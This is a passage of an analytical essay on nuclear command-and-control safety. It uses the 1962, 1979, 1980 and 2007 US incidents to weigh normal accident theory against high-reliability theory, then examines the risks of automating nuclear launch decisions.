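- recruitment and a culture that put safety first
- continuous operation, vigilance and training
- learning from accidents and near misses
- simulation and imagination of possible failures.

Nuclear forces seem to meet several of these conditions. Satellites and radars provide separate warnings, and crews train constantly. The high-reliability school disagrees with Perrow most sharply over redundancy. It holds that a spare part or a second check makes up for the failure of the first, while Perrow holds that it is also one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) offers a third view, arguing that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and that engineers need to analyse the safety of the system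 as a whole.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of American nuclear forces. There had never been an accidental nuclear detonation, and Sagan wanted to know whether the armed forces had prevented one through good design or had been "extremely lucky". The high-reliability school would expect the records to show backups that worked and mistakes that people reported and fixed, whereas Perrow would expect safeguards that failed together and lessons that went unlearned.

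Sagan also thought Perrow paid too little attention to what people in organisations want. A bomber command has to keep its aircraft both safe and ready to take off within minutes, which is one form of the always/never dilemma. Its officers also care about budgets and careers. According to Perrow, Sagan found that group interests, pressure to get the work done and "macho" values took priority over safety.

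Redundancy can make a system less safe by hiding common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people thought were independent. In a conference summary also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan said that adding safety devices to very complex organisations often has this effect, and he predicted greater risks for states just beginning to build nuclear forces.

Secrecy keeps other units and other countries from learning about a mistake. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) describes a workshop where fifty specialists thought that the people who run nuclear command systems share far too little about their failures. One proposal was a "worst practice guide". Blame similarly keeps an organisation from learning from its own mistakes. If investigators can blame an operator, managers can just retrain or replace that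 person and leave the system as it is.

Perrow reports that Sagan tested both theories against the accidents and near misses and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow is not a neutral judge, and the incidents provide some support for each theory.

### The emergency radars of October 1962

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, its missile-warning radars all faced north. The Air Force quickly turned three other radars towards the island in a programme called Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reprints long passages from Sagan's history of the programme.

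The best of the three radars, at Moorestown in New Jersey, began monitoring Cuba on 24 October. The first backup, in Texas, was not ready until the 28th, and its maintenance crews lacked spare parts and instructions. The second backup, in Alabama, was out of action for more than 16 per cent of the emergency. For the first few days, classified messages between the Alabama site and its headquarters took over two hours.

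On the afternoon of 26 October, a Titan II missile took off from Florida on a test flight towards the South Atlantic. Nobody had told the radar crew at Moorestown, who expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile from Cuba and its impact. They were shocked to see the Titan on their screens. After a few tense minutes, the radar showed it flying south-east, away from the United States, and they realised that it was American.

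The Pentagon had postponed a Thor launch that would have crossed Cuba on 24 October, in case Soviet or Cuban forces mistook it for an attack. Apparently nobody thought that American radar crews could make the same mistake about an American missile. The test flights and the emergency radars each made sense separately, but running both at once caused the trouble, much as Perrow's theory predicts.

The operators had no working backup and caught the error themselves by watching the missile's track. An officer then flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of launches, and the test centre changed its procedures the next day. American missile tests apparently caused no more false alarms during the crisis. The high-reliability school expects this kind of quick learning.

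Official reports written after the crisis mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same radars in any future confrontation. Sagan found at least three false warnings when he checked the sites' logbooks, unit histories and the memories of people who were there. The crews had learned something, but an officer who relied on the official reports to plan for the next crisis would have learned almost nothing.

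### The training tape of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's war room showed a massive Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software on NORAD's computers when the simulation somehow moved into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and people still usually tell the story that way.

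Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Meanwhile, officers compared the display, which showed over 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, with data straight from the sensors. The radars were working normally and detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the false alarm to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown said that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute and judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's report is probably more reliable on this point because he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm, for a president who could check it.

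Brown also had reasons to be reassuring. A later National Security Archive publication reports that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning appeared, that an "attack was underway". This is hard to reconcile with a conclusive judgement in under six minutes, unless the command posts disagreed.

Even the best-known story about these alarms is uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a call at three in the morning about 2,200 Soviet missiles and decided not to wake his wife because he thought everyone would soon be dead. The former CIA director Robert Gates retold this as part of the November incident, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball dates the call to June 1980.

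The timing helped the officers. Tensions were fairly low, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, so people were sceptical from the start. The same display would have been easier to believe in a serious crisis.

Before the alarm, NORAD knew that testing on the live system was a problem and had asked for a separate computer, but its superiors refused, citing "lack of funds". Approvals for a separate test site normally took 12 to 18 months, but after the alarm they took less than two months. GAO put the site's cost at $16 million and thought it should prevent another alarm of this type.

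The organisation fixed the specific fault, but only after the failure its own staff had worried about. Brown had told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated" well before the new site existed. At that stage, the remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer without telling everybody first. Brown also found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computers. Within seven months, NORAD's computers produced another false warning of attack.

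### The chip failure of June 1980

Hart and Goldwater investigated the next incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any sign of an attack, but SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Then the war room's display also began to show submarine-launched missiles.

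The cause was a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip changed some zeros to twos at random. NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending, so they couldn't see that they were reporting missiles to the other command posts.

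Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. They told investigators they had decided this because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The duty officer in the war room then called a threat assessment conference, a formal discussion among senior officers, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. Under the procedure for such a conference, the Pacific commander's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

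This case fits Perrow's theory best of the four. The broken chip was a trivial fault, but it mattered because the line check looked like an attack warning and NORAD couldn't see its own messages. The line check was also a safety measure, like the new device that failed at Three Mile Island. But redundancy also helped stop the error, because SAC and the war room received some satellite and radar data directly and did not have to rely on NORAD alone.

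On 6 June, engineers looking for the fault ran the system in the same configuration, and it produced the same false attack warning. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that some bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the line check, added software to catch altered messages and installed a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that in most conditions they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data before sending crews to their aircraft.

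These repairs were sensible, and NORAD had already learned something, since it had not launched fighters this time. Officials told the press about a 46-cent chip. Sagan saw this as blaming a part, or in 1979 a person, to avoid admitting that the organisation had designed the system badly. Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

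The investigators disagreed about the underlying problem. Hart and Goldwater thought that purchasing rules were leaving NORAD with obsolete computers. GAO found no connection between those rules and the failures, and blamed the computer programme's delays on fragmented management and an order to use standard military computers that could not do NORAD's work. Hart and Goldwater were also troubled that several Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, though they found no evidence that this had caused the June alarms.

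Progress on these larger problems was slow. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped". The Pentagon had promised replacement computers by 1987 but by 1985 expected them in 1992 at the earliest. NORAD and the other command posts also processed data differently, so the same information could produce different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later.

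False alarms were also routine. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. Few went further. One that did, on 3 October 1979, began when a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile launched off Oregon. Brzezinski's assistant William Odom took the call at 4 a.m. and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

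Frequent alarms give officers practice at spotting errors but may also make them complacent, as the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman feared. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy could exploit that confusion to delay retaliation.

### When one side's precaution is the other side's warning

A bomber crew that starts its engines during a false alarm is trying to avoid being killed on the runway. Hart and Goldwater called the Strategic Air Command's order to start engines prudent, and on its own it was. But a Soviet officer could have seen the same activity as preparation for an attack.

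Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the two superpowers' forces had become something like one tightly coupled system. When one side took precautions, the other's sensors could detect them and prompt it to take its own, which the first side would then detect. In this account, both governments can act cautiously at every step and still end up far closer to war than either intended.

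A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a false alarm leads one side to raise its readiness by 10 points, and each side answers any rise on the other side with a rise g times as large. The first side's total rise is then

10 / (1 − g²)

If g is 0.5, the first side stops at about 13 points, so the false alarm does little harm. If g is 0.9, it reaches about 53. If g is 1 or more, the rises never die out, and the two sides keep alerting until they run out of measures to take or somebody decides to stop. The value of g probably depends on how frightened the two governments already are, so an alarm that would fade in an ordinary week might not fade in a crisis.

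Bruce Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that American safeguards had weakened after the late 1970s, when military planners added an option to launch under attack to their war plans. According to the National Security Archive, the older safeguards included waiting for confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened. In Perrow's terms, the change removed slack from the system. A high state of alert is much more dangerous when the launch order that comes next does not have to wait for an explosion.

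After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and set off a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 provide little evidence of such a reaction. It isn't clear that Soviet sensors detected the November 1979 alert, and Leonid Brezhnev complained about it three days after American newspapers had reported it.

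The two governments handled the complaint badly. Brezhnev wrote that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Officials in Washington could have used the exchange to explain what an American alert involves and how it ends, which might have lowered g. Instead, their reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Shulman had thought the proposed wording insulting and had pointed out that the Americans could not really blame the Soviet leaders for worrying.

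### Six missiles from Minot

In the last case, on 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Everyone involved thought the missiles were unarmed. The mistake involved neither a warning of attack nor time pressure.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The Air Force was moving old missiles, six to a pylon (the frame that attaches them to a wing), after removing their warheads. Staff at Minot decided to swap one pylon for another whose parts were closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used each day. The crew that opened the storage building therefore took out the pylon from the original plan, whose missiles still had their warheads.

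The storage crew, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the bomber's own crew each had to check what the missiles carried, but none did so properly. The bomber crew had the last chance before takeoff. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an officer inspected only one of the two pylons, the one with the unarmed missiles. At Barksdale, the aircraft sat on the ramp for nine hours before a crew came to unload it. That crew had just as much reason to expect unarmed missiles, but it followed the procedure and found the warheads.

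The crews at Minot shared a belief that the missiles were unarmed, so their four checks were not independent. If four independent crews each missed the warheads one time in twenty, all four would miss them only once in 160,000 flights. But if a shared belief leads all four to skip the check on one flight in 100, the overall risk is about one in 100, and adding a fifth crew with the same belief hardly changes it.

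Extra checks can even increase the risk. Suppose a crew misses the warheads 2 per cent of the time when it knows it is the only safeguard, but 40 per cent of the time when it is one of four crews counting on each other. All four crews then miss them 2.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than one crew working alone. Sagan made a general version of this argument in 1996, when he suggested that redundancy may do more harm than good.

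The checks at Minot had been getting weaker for years. Crews had started hitching up the trailer during the first inspection, which should have taken 45 minutes. They had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones, but by 2007 a single sheet of paper was enough. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record each time bomber weapons changed hands. Some crews did not think that "verifying" the payload required looking at it. Inspectors had noticed none of these changes.

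Perrow would probably not count this as a normal accident. He called the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and elsewhere avoidable because people had made large mistakes, and this one was avoidable for the same reason. Sagan's additions to Perrow's theory explain it better. After the Cold War, nuclear work in the Air Force lost prestige and attention from senior leaders, and crews under ordinary pressure to finish a job found quicker ways to do it.

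The Defense Science Board found that at least a decade of credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons had produced little lasting response. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) still called the safety and security of its nuclear weapons "sound", but agreed that focus and expertise had declined.

In June 2008 the secretary of the Air Force and its chief of staff resigned over this and other incidents, according to The Black Vault's *Bent Spear*. That October the Air Force announced a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that a follow-up review, more than three years after the flight, found progress but also serious remaining problems. One recommendation was to inspect nuclear units less often, which suggests that the Air Force had first responded to missed checks by adding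 too many.

### What decades without a detonation prove

Defenders of the present system can answer that none of these incidents came close to a nuclear explosion. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 the country was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. An officer would have had to call a further conference that included the president, which nobody had ever done as of 1980. Brown told Carter that the system corrects errors before they can cascade dangerously. The broader record seems to support them, since no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authority in about eighty years, despite thousands of false signals and several severe crises.

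The record of no unintended detonations is evidence that the risk is low, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the annual chance of an unintended detonation is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Eighty years without one would be 99 per cent likely in the first case and 45 per cent likely in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should now be about 69 per cent confident in the lower risk. This leaves a 31 per cent chance that the annual risk is 1 in 100, a rate that is alarmingly high for a system meant to run indefinitely.

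Perrow's later work on chemical accidents suggests that a dangerous system may have a clean record because a disaster requires several conditions to coincide. Hundreds of plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal, which killed at least 4,000 people. The American government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that were potentially as deadly, but each time another condition was missing, such as an unfavourable wind or people living nearby. A false warning of a missile attack may likewise need to coincide with a bad crisis and another misleading signal before it leads to war.

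Sagan responded by looking at how the near misses ended. He thought the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been more hostile. Officers would then have been more nervous and might have launched bombers or done something worse. A near miss supports the optimists if a safeguard worked as its designers intended, but it is a warning if the outcome depended on good timing.

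By that standard, the evidence is mixed. The direct links from sensors to command posts were a deliberate safeguard, and they worked in 1979 and 1980. The Moorestown crew coped with a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that safety did not depend only on calm times. But nobody had planned for the Moorestown radar to work alone, and it was luck that the November 1979 false alarm came at a politically calm time.

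Perrow complained that investigators blame accidents on the conditions they find afterwards, without looking at all the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Sagan's study of near misses is open to the same objection, because the archives contain few records of days when the same flaws existed and nothing happened. Normal accident theory, on which Sagan relies, is also difficult to refute, since its supporters can treat any accident as confirmation and any quiet period as a sign that such accidents are rare. The theory helps identify where failures might occur, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how likely a nuclear war is.

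### Who caused the failures and who caught them

| Case | What people did to cause it | What a machine did to cause it | Who caught it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Nobody told the radar crew about a missile test | Nothing; the radar was right | Radar operators, by watching the missile's track | Advance notice of tests within a day, but official reports left out the false warnings |
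| 1979 | Staff tested software on the live warning system | Possibly something; nobody could reproduce the fault | Officers who compared the display with the sensors | A separate test site, which NORAD had requested earlier |
| 1980 | Designers made a line check look like an attack warning | A chip altered the numbers | Officers at several command posts, in the same way | New message format and error checks; new computers only much later |
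| 2007 | One crew took the wrong missiles and three more failed to notice | Nothing | The unloading crew at Barksdale, by following the procedure | Resignations and a new command, after a decade of warnings |

People helped cause all four failures and also caught them. Only the 1980 failure clearly began with a broken machine, and it went as far as it did because of choices people had made years before.

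The people who caught the errors were never the ones who had made them. They could also check the mistaken message or paperwork against a radar track, data direct from a satellite, or the missile itself. Machines supplied much of that evidence in the three warning cases. The Barksdale crew only had to look at the missile. The crews at Minot could have done the same but didn't, so a person with access to the evidence is not much of a safeguard unless that person checks it.

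The four incidents are also a biased sample because they are the ones that became famous. When software rejects a corrupted message, the Senate doesn't investigate and historians don't hear about it. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment, although its staff thought there were two or three a year. Machines may therefore catch more mistakes than these cases suggest, and people may miss some that nobody has discovered.

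## How automation changes organisational failure

Automation would prevent some of the mistakes behind the four American incidents between 1962 and 2007, but it would also remove some of the people who noticed them.

The flight from Minot is the strongest example in favour of automation. A radiation detector at the gate of the storage area would have worked regardless of what the four crews believed. If a shared belief that the missiles are unarmed causes the human checks to fail on one flight in 100, and the detector fails one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, live warheads would get past both about once in 10,000 flights.

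A detector like this is also safe to automate, because it can only hold a missile back and a false alarm causes an hour's delay. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes lower-risk uses of AI as those with small stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for judging performance and a way to isolate the system if it fails. The detector meets all four conditions. Automated launch has enormous stakes and leaves no time for review, and its designers have no real attacks to test it on.

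People caught the false warnings of 1962, 1979 and 1980 because they doubted them and had a few minutes to check. Software could compare a display with direct sensor data faster than a person, but only if a designer had foreseen that kind of fault. Before June 1980, nobody at NORAD seems to have foreseen that a routine line check could produce a false report of incoming missiles.

### Where the human decisions go

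An automated launch system still depends on human decisions. People make most of them months or years before a crisis, usually in secret.

| Decision | Who makes it | When | How a mistake might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | Officers and engineers who write the rules | Years before | An event that the rules do not fit |
| Which examples the software learns from | Whoever selects and labels the data | Years before | Tests with data from another source |
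| How sure the system must be before it fires | Senior commanders | Before the crisis | A false launch or a missed attack |
| Which response fits which attack | The president, in Lowther and McGiffin's design | Soon after an election | Perhaps never, unless someone repeats the exercise |
| Whether a repair or update is safe | Maintenance staff and contractors | All the time | Inspection |
| Whether to switch the system on | The president | During the crisis | Too late to matter |

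Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that algorithms are "only as good as their designers" and that a team without social scientists and military operators will build a flawed model. This is sensible, but it means that a peacetime hiring decision could affect whether a country starts a nuclear war.

They also describe a much simpler machine that shows the same shift. Early B-52 bombers, they write, had a system that would detonate the nuclear weapons if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. Whoever chose the altitude decided in advance where the bombs could go off, without knowing what would be underneath.

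*Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, which investigators often overlook. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but investigators later found problems with the navigation software. In its own review, the Navy criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who had trained on older equipment.

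A government may also automate without ever making one clear decision to do so. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) said that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing, and they expected it to spread gradually. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that AI tools with no obvious nuclear role, such as software that analyses images or language models that help plan missions, can amplify other inputs to nuclear decisions. An engineer who updates one of these tools might influence a launch decision without knowing it.

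This weakens the bottleneck argument that automation leaves an enemy nobody to exploit. An enemy could bribe an engineer, threaten a contractor's family or slip false examples into the training data, and would have years to do it. The change still helps crisis stability somewhat, because killing the engineer who wrote the rules achieves nothing once the system is running, so an enemy has no reason to hurry. The danger is an enemy who corrupted the system long before the crisis and enters it knowing that the system will fail.

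Automation also removes people who might refuse to act on a bad order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how soldiers can question an order, carry it out slowly or reject it as plainly illegal. If obedient machines replace them, a corrupted order spreads through the whole force unopposed. Torges writes mainly about conventional forces. American nuclear launch crews already have very little room to refuse, though enough of them acting together can still stop a launch.

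One safeguard Torges takes from nuclear command is to limit how much of the force any single point controls. A government could connect its automated system to only a few missiles, enough to make an attacker hesitate. That would reduce the damage from a false launch, although even a few missiles would probably provoke nuclear retaliation.

### Removing the pause

A leader who takes five minutes to decide makes the system a little less tightly coupled, even if the leader does nothing useful, because other people keep checking the warning during that time.

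Suppose officers investigating a false alarm have a 40 per cent chance of recognising it in each minute. They will catch 95 per cent of false alarms within six minutes, roughly the time Harold Brown said his officers needed in 1979. If the system fires after two minutes, they will catch only 64 per cent, so the share of false alarms that end in a launch rises from 5 to 36 per cent even though the sensors and officers are no worse.

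Designers could build in a pause, as Perimeter's designers reportedly did, but that would give up much of the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want. A pause also helps only if new evidence arrives during it, or if someone is there to ask a question the designers didn't anticipate.

Two automated systems can also react to each other. In the earlier model of alerts, suppose that each side fully matches every 10-point rise on the other (g = 1) and that one side becomes ready to launch at 50. A false alarm takes that side to 10, and four rounds of action and reaction take it to 50. These eight responses take four hours if people need half an hour for each, which leaves time for somebody to telephone the other capital, but only 80 seconds if software needs ten seconds for each.

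The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example of programs reacting to one another. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes. Different firms had written the programs, and each responded to prices that the others were helping to move. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped end the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades.

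The crash is a fairly good model for automated alerts between rivals, since nobody could have found the problem by testing one program alone. It is a poor model for what happens afterwards, because an exchange has the authority to halt all its traders at once, while no one has that authority over two nuclear powers, and nobody can cancel a launch.

### Several algorithms that must agree

Lowther and McGiffin guard against error mainly by requiring several algorithms "of differing design" to all agree, with a person stepping in if they do not. They compare this to the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes that rarely line up with those in the next.

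The mathematics looks excellent if the algorithms fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 trials. Three will all be wrong together once in a billion trials:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

If a tenth of each algorithm's errors are common-cause failures, which make all the algorithms fail at once, these failures alone produce a unanimous false report once in 10,000 trials. That is 100,000 times as often as if all the errors were independent.

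| Algorithms that must agree | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if a tenth of errors share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in a million billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

Adding algorithms beyond the second makes almost no difference. The risk of a false launch depends instead on the share of errors with a common cause. With one trial a day, staying within the earlier limit of one false launch in 1.2 million days would require that no more than about one error in 1,200 have a common cause.

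Ensuring that redundant warning algorithms fail independently would be very hard. Three algorithms using data from the same satellite would all have received the sunlight signal that the Soviet system mistook for missile launches in 1983. They might also share a specification, a contractor or a set of simulated attacks. Even if their result was correct, a fault later in the system could corrupt it, as NORAD's faulty chip did in 1980.

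Lowther and McGiffin offer a better model in the existing practice of checking infrared satellites against radars, which sunlight on clouds should not fool. They also note that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 but no accidental nuclear detonation, which they credit to redundant safety features inside the weapons. Unlike those features, which had to survive crashes and fires, warning software faces an enemy who may search for a single trick that fools every algorithm.

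Human review helps less than it appears to. With the numbers above, the algorithms would disagree in about three trials in 1,000. At one trial a day, a person would have to step in about once a year, out of practice and with unclear evidence and little time. An enemy who could confuse one algorithm could also trigger a review at will, which would bring back the human bottleneck.

The person would also review only the cases in which at least one algorithm was right. If a common cause made all three wrong in the same way, their outputs would match and nobody would check them. An officer who checked every alarm and caught four out of five false ones would cut the rate of undetected unanimous errors from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 if the officer had evidence from outside the system, while adding a fourth algorithm would not change the rate.

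### A cruiser, a missile battery and an airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

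The ship's Aegis combat system data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but in the last 20 or 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. The crew had also taken it for an F-14 fighter after detecting a military identification signal. The equipment's range setting had to be moved by hand, and an operator had left it on the airport, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. Investigators thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

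Kahn and colleagues write that a computer identified the airliner as civilian, which goes further than the official account. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to make that judgement. Still, the incident seems to support automation, because software would not have confused climbing with descending.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, doubted that either mistake decided the outcome. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", it was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings, and the rules allowed captains to act before anyone fired at them. The chairman had an interest in defending the crew and was probably too generous to it. But if he was right, a machine following the same rules would also have fired, and the people who wrote "assumed hostile" into the procedure had already made much of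 the decision.

The crew of the *Vincennes* expected trouble around 4 July because of intelligence warnings. A president who receives a missile warning would face a similar deadline and a similar expectation of attack. Rogers might have lost his ship by waiting, whereas a president who waited could still retaliate with submarines at sea. The chairman recommended displaying more clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have addressed the altitude error without giving the computer control of the missiles.

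The Patriot air-defence system was much more automated. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it misclassified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as enemy missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). The Patriots fired only 11 times in all, Breaking Defense reports.

Army researchers who reviewed the shootdowns looked into a "lack of vigilance" among crews and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, traces the problem to the organisation, whose training had put too little emphasis on checking the machine's reports.

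Adding more people to watch the screen may not help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. Personal accountability reduced errors more than following procedure alone did.

Patriot is the closest of these cases to nuclear warning, because software classified an object as a missile and people had very little time to question it. Removing the crews would not have saved the two aircraft, since the software had already misclassified them. An advocate of full automation could still blame the half-automated arrangement, which Hawley calls a "dangerous middle ground".

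Boeing's 737 MAX had a program that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had designed the program to rely on a single sensor at a time and had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The day before the first crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft had the same sensor fault, switched off the automatic control and landed safely. The fault had still not been fixed when the aircraft took off the next morning.

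In the 737 MAX crashes, the decisions that mattered most were those of designers, managers and maintenance staff. Nuclear command has more sensors and checks than the 737 MAX had, so the technical resemblance is limited. The organisational resemblance is closer, because the pilots could not question a program that nobody had told them about. Airlines also had thousands of flights on which the flaw could appear, and regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, whereas a faulty automated launch system might give no warning before its first disaster.

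### What defenders can answer

Human-run nuclear command already has most of these faults. Military planners write the president's options in advance, and somebody sets how confident warning officers must be before they place the call. The failures of the crews at Minot had a common cause, and launching before incoming warheads land is about as tightly coupled as a human decision can be. Lowther and McGiffin add that the president has never practised for the event.

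Software also has some organisational advantages. Engineers can replay an error, correct it and install the correction everywhere, whereas human organisations can lose what they learn. The lessons of the false warnings in 1962 never reached the official reports, and experienced crews take their knowledge with them when they leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that AI could strengthen human control of nuclear weapons in some settings.

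This is a good answer to the claim that automation introduces human error into a system that was free of it, but it does not show that automated launch would reduce the total amount of error. The voting calculation depends most on how often officers or algorithms make the same mistake at the same time, and nobody has measured which group does so more often.

Comparing automated launch with today's arrangements also favours automation too much, because the human system could be improved. Presidents could take part in exercises, as Lowther and McGiffin themselves suggest, without handing the launch decision to a machine. Engineers could install detectors and error checks while leaving officers free to doubt the results. Automated launch has a clear advantage over a human system improved in these ways only if the people in it are dead, cut off or too frightened to act.

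### Fail-safe reviews

The phrase "fail-safe" comes from engineering. According to Berghofer's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), a US Air Force memorandum applied it to nuclear bombers in 1958. Bombers could take off during an alert but would turn back unless they received a specific order to go on. With Perimeter, by contrast, silence from the leaders is one of the conditions for a launch. Lowther and McGiffin trace their idea to the dead man's switch on a tram, but that switch stops the tram when the driver collapses.

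A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of how nuclear systems might fail. The United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states known to have carried out any. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the first, from 1990 to 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) explains that the committee had to consider both halves of the always/never dilemma. The committee heard from outside experts, used "red teams" to attack its own findings and took account of dissent, which should all make shared beliefs less likely to go unchallenged.

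Most of its conclusions are still secret. The one clear result is that the Navy added coded locks to its submarine missiles, finishing in 1996 or 1997. The locks made it much harder for a submarine's officers to start a war by themselves, but they also made retaliation depend more heavily on somebody surviving to send the codes.

The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, but little is publicly known about the results. Such devices would restore up to half an hour in which to reconsider, which could be invaluable after a mistaken launch. But an enemy that stole the codes could destroy a real retaliatory strike in flight, and a leader who could still call off an attack could be intimidated until the warheads landed.

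A review doesn't force anyone to fix the faults it finds. Congress ordered a second review in a law for the 2022 financial year. It covered the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack, according to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022). Berghofer writes that the reviewers finished shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that by October the administration had said nothing publicly about their findings.

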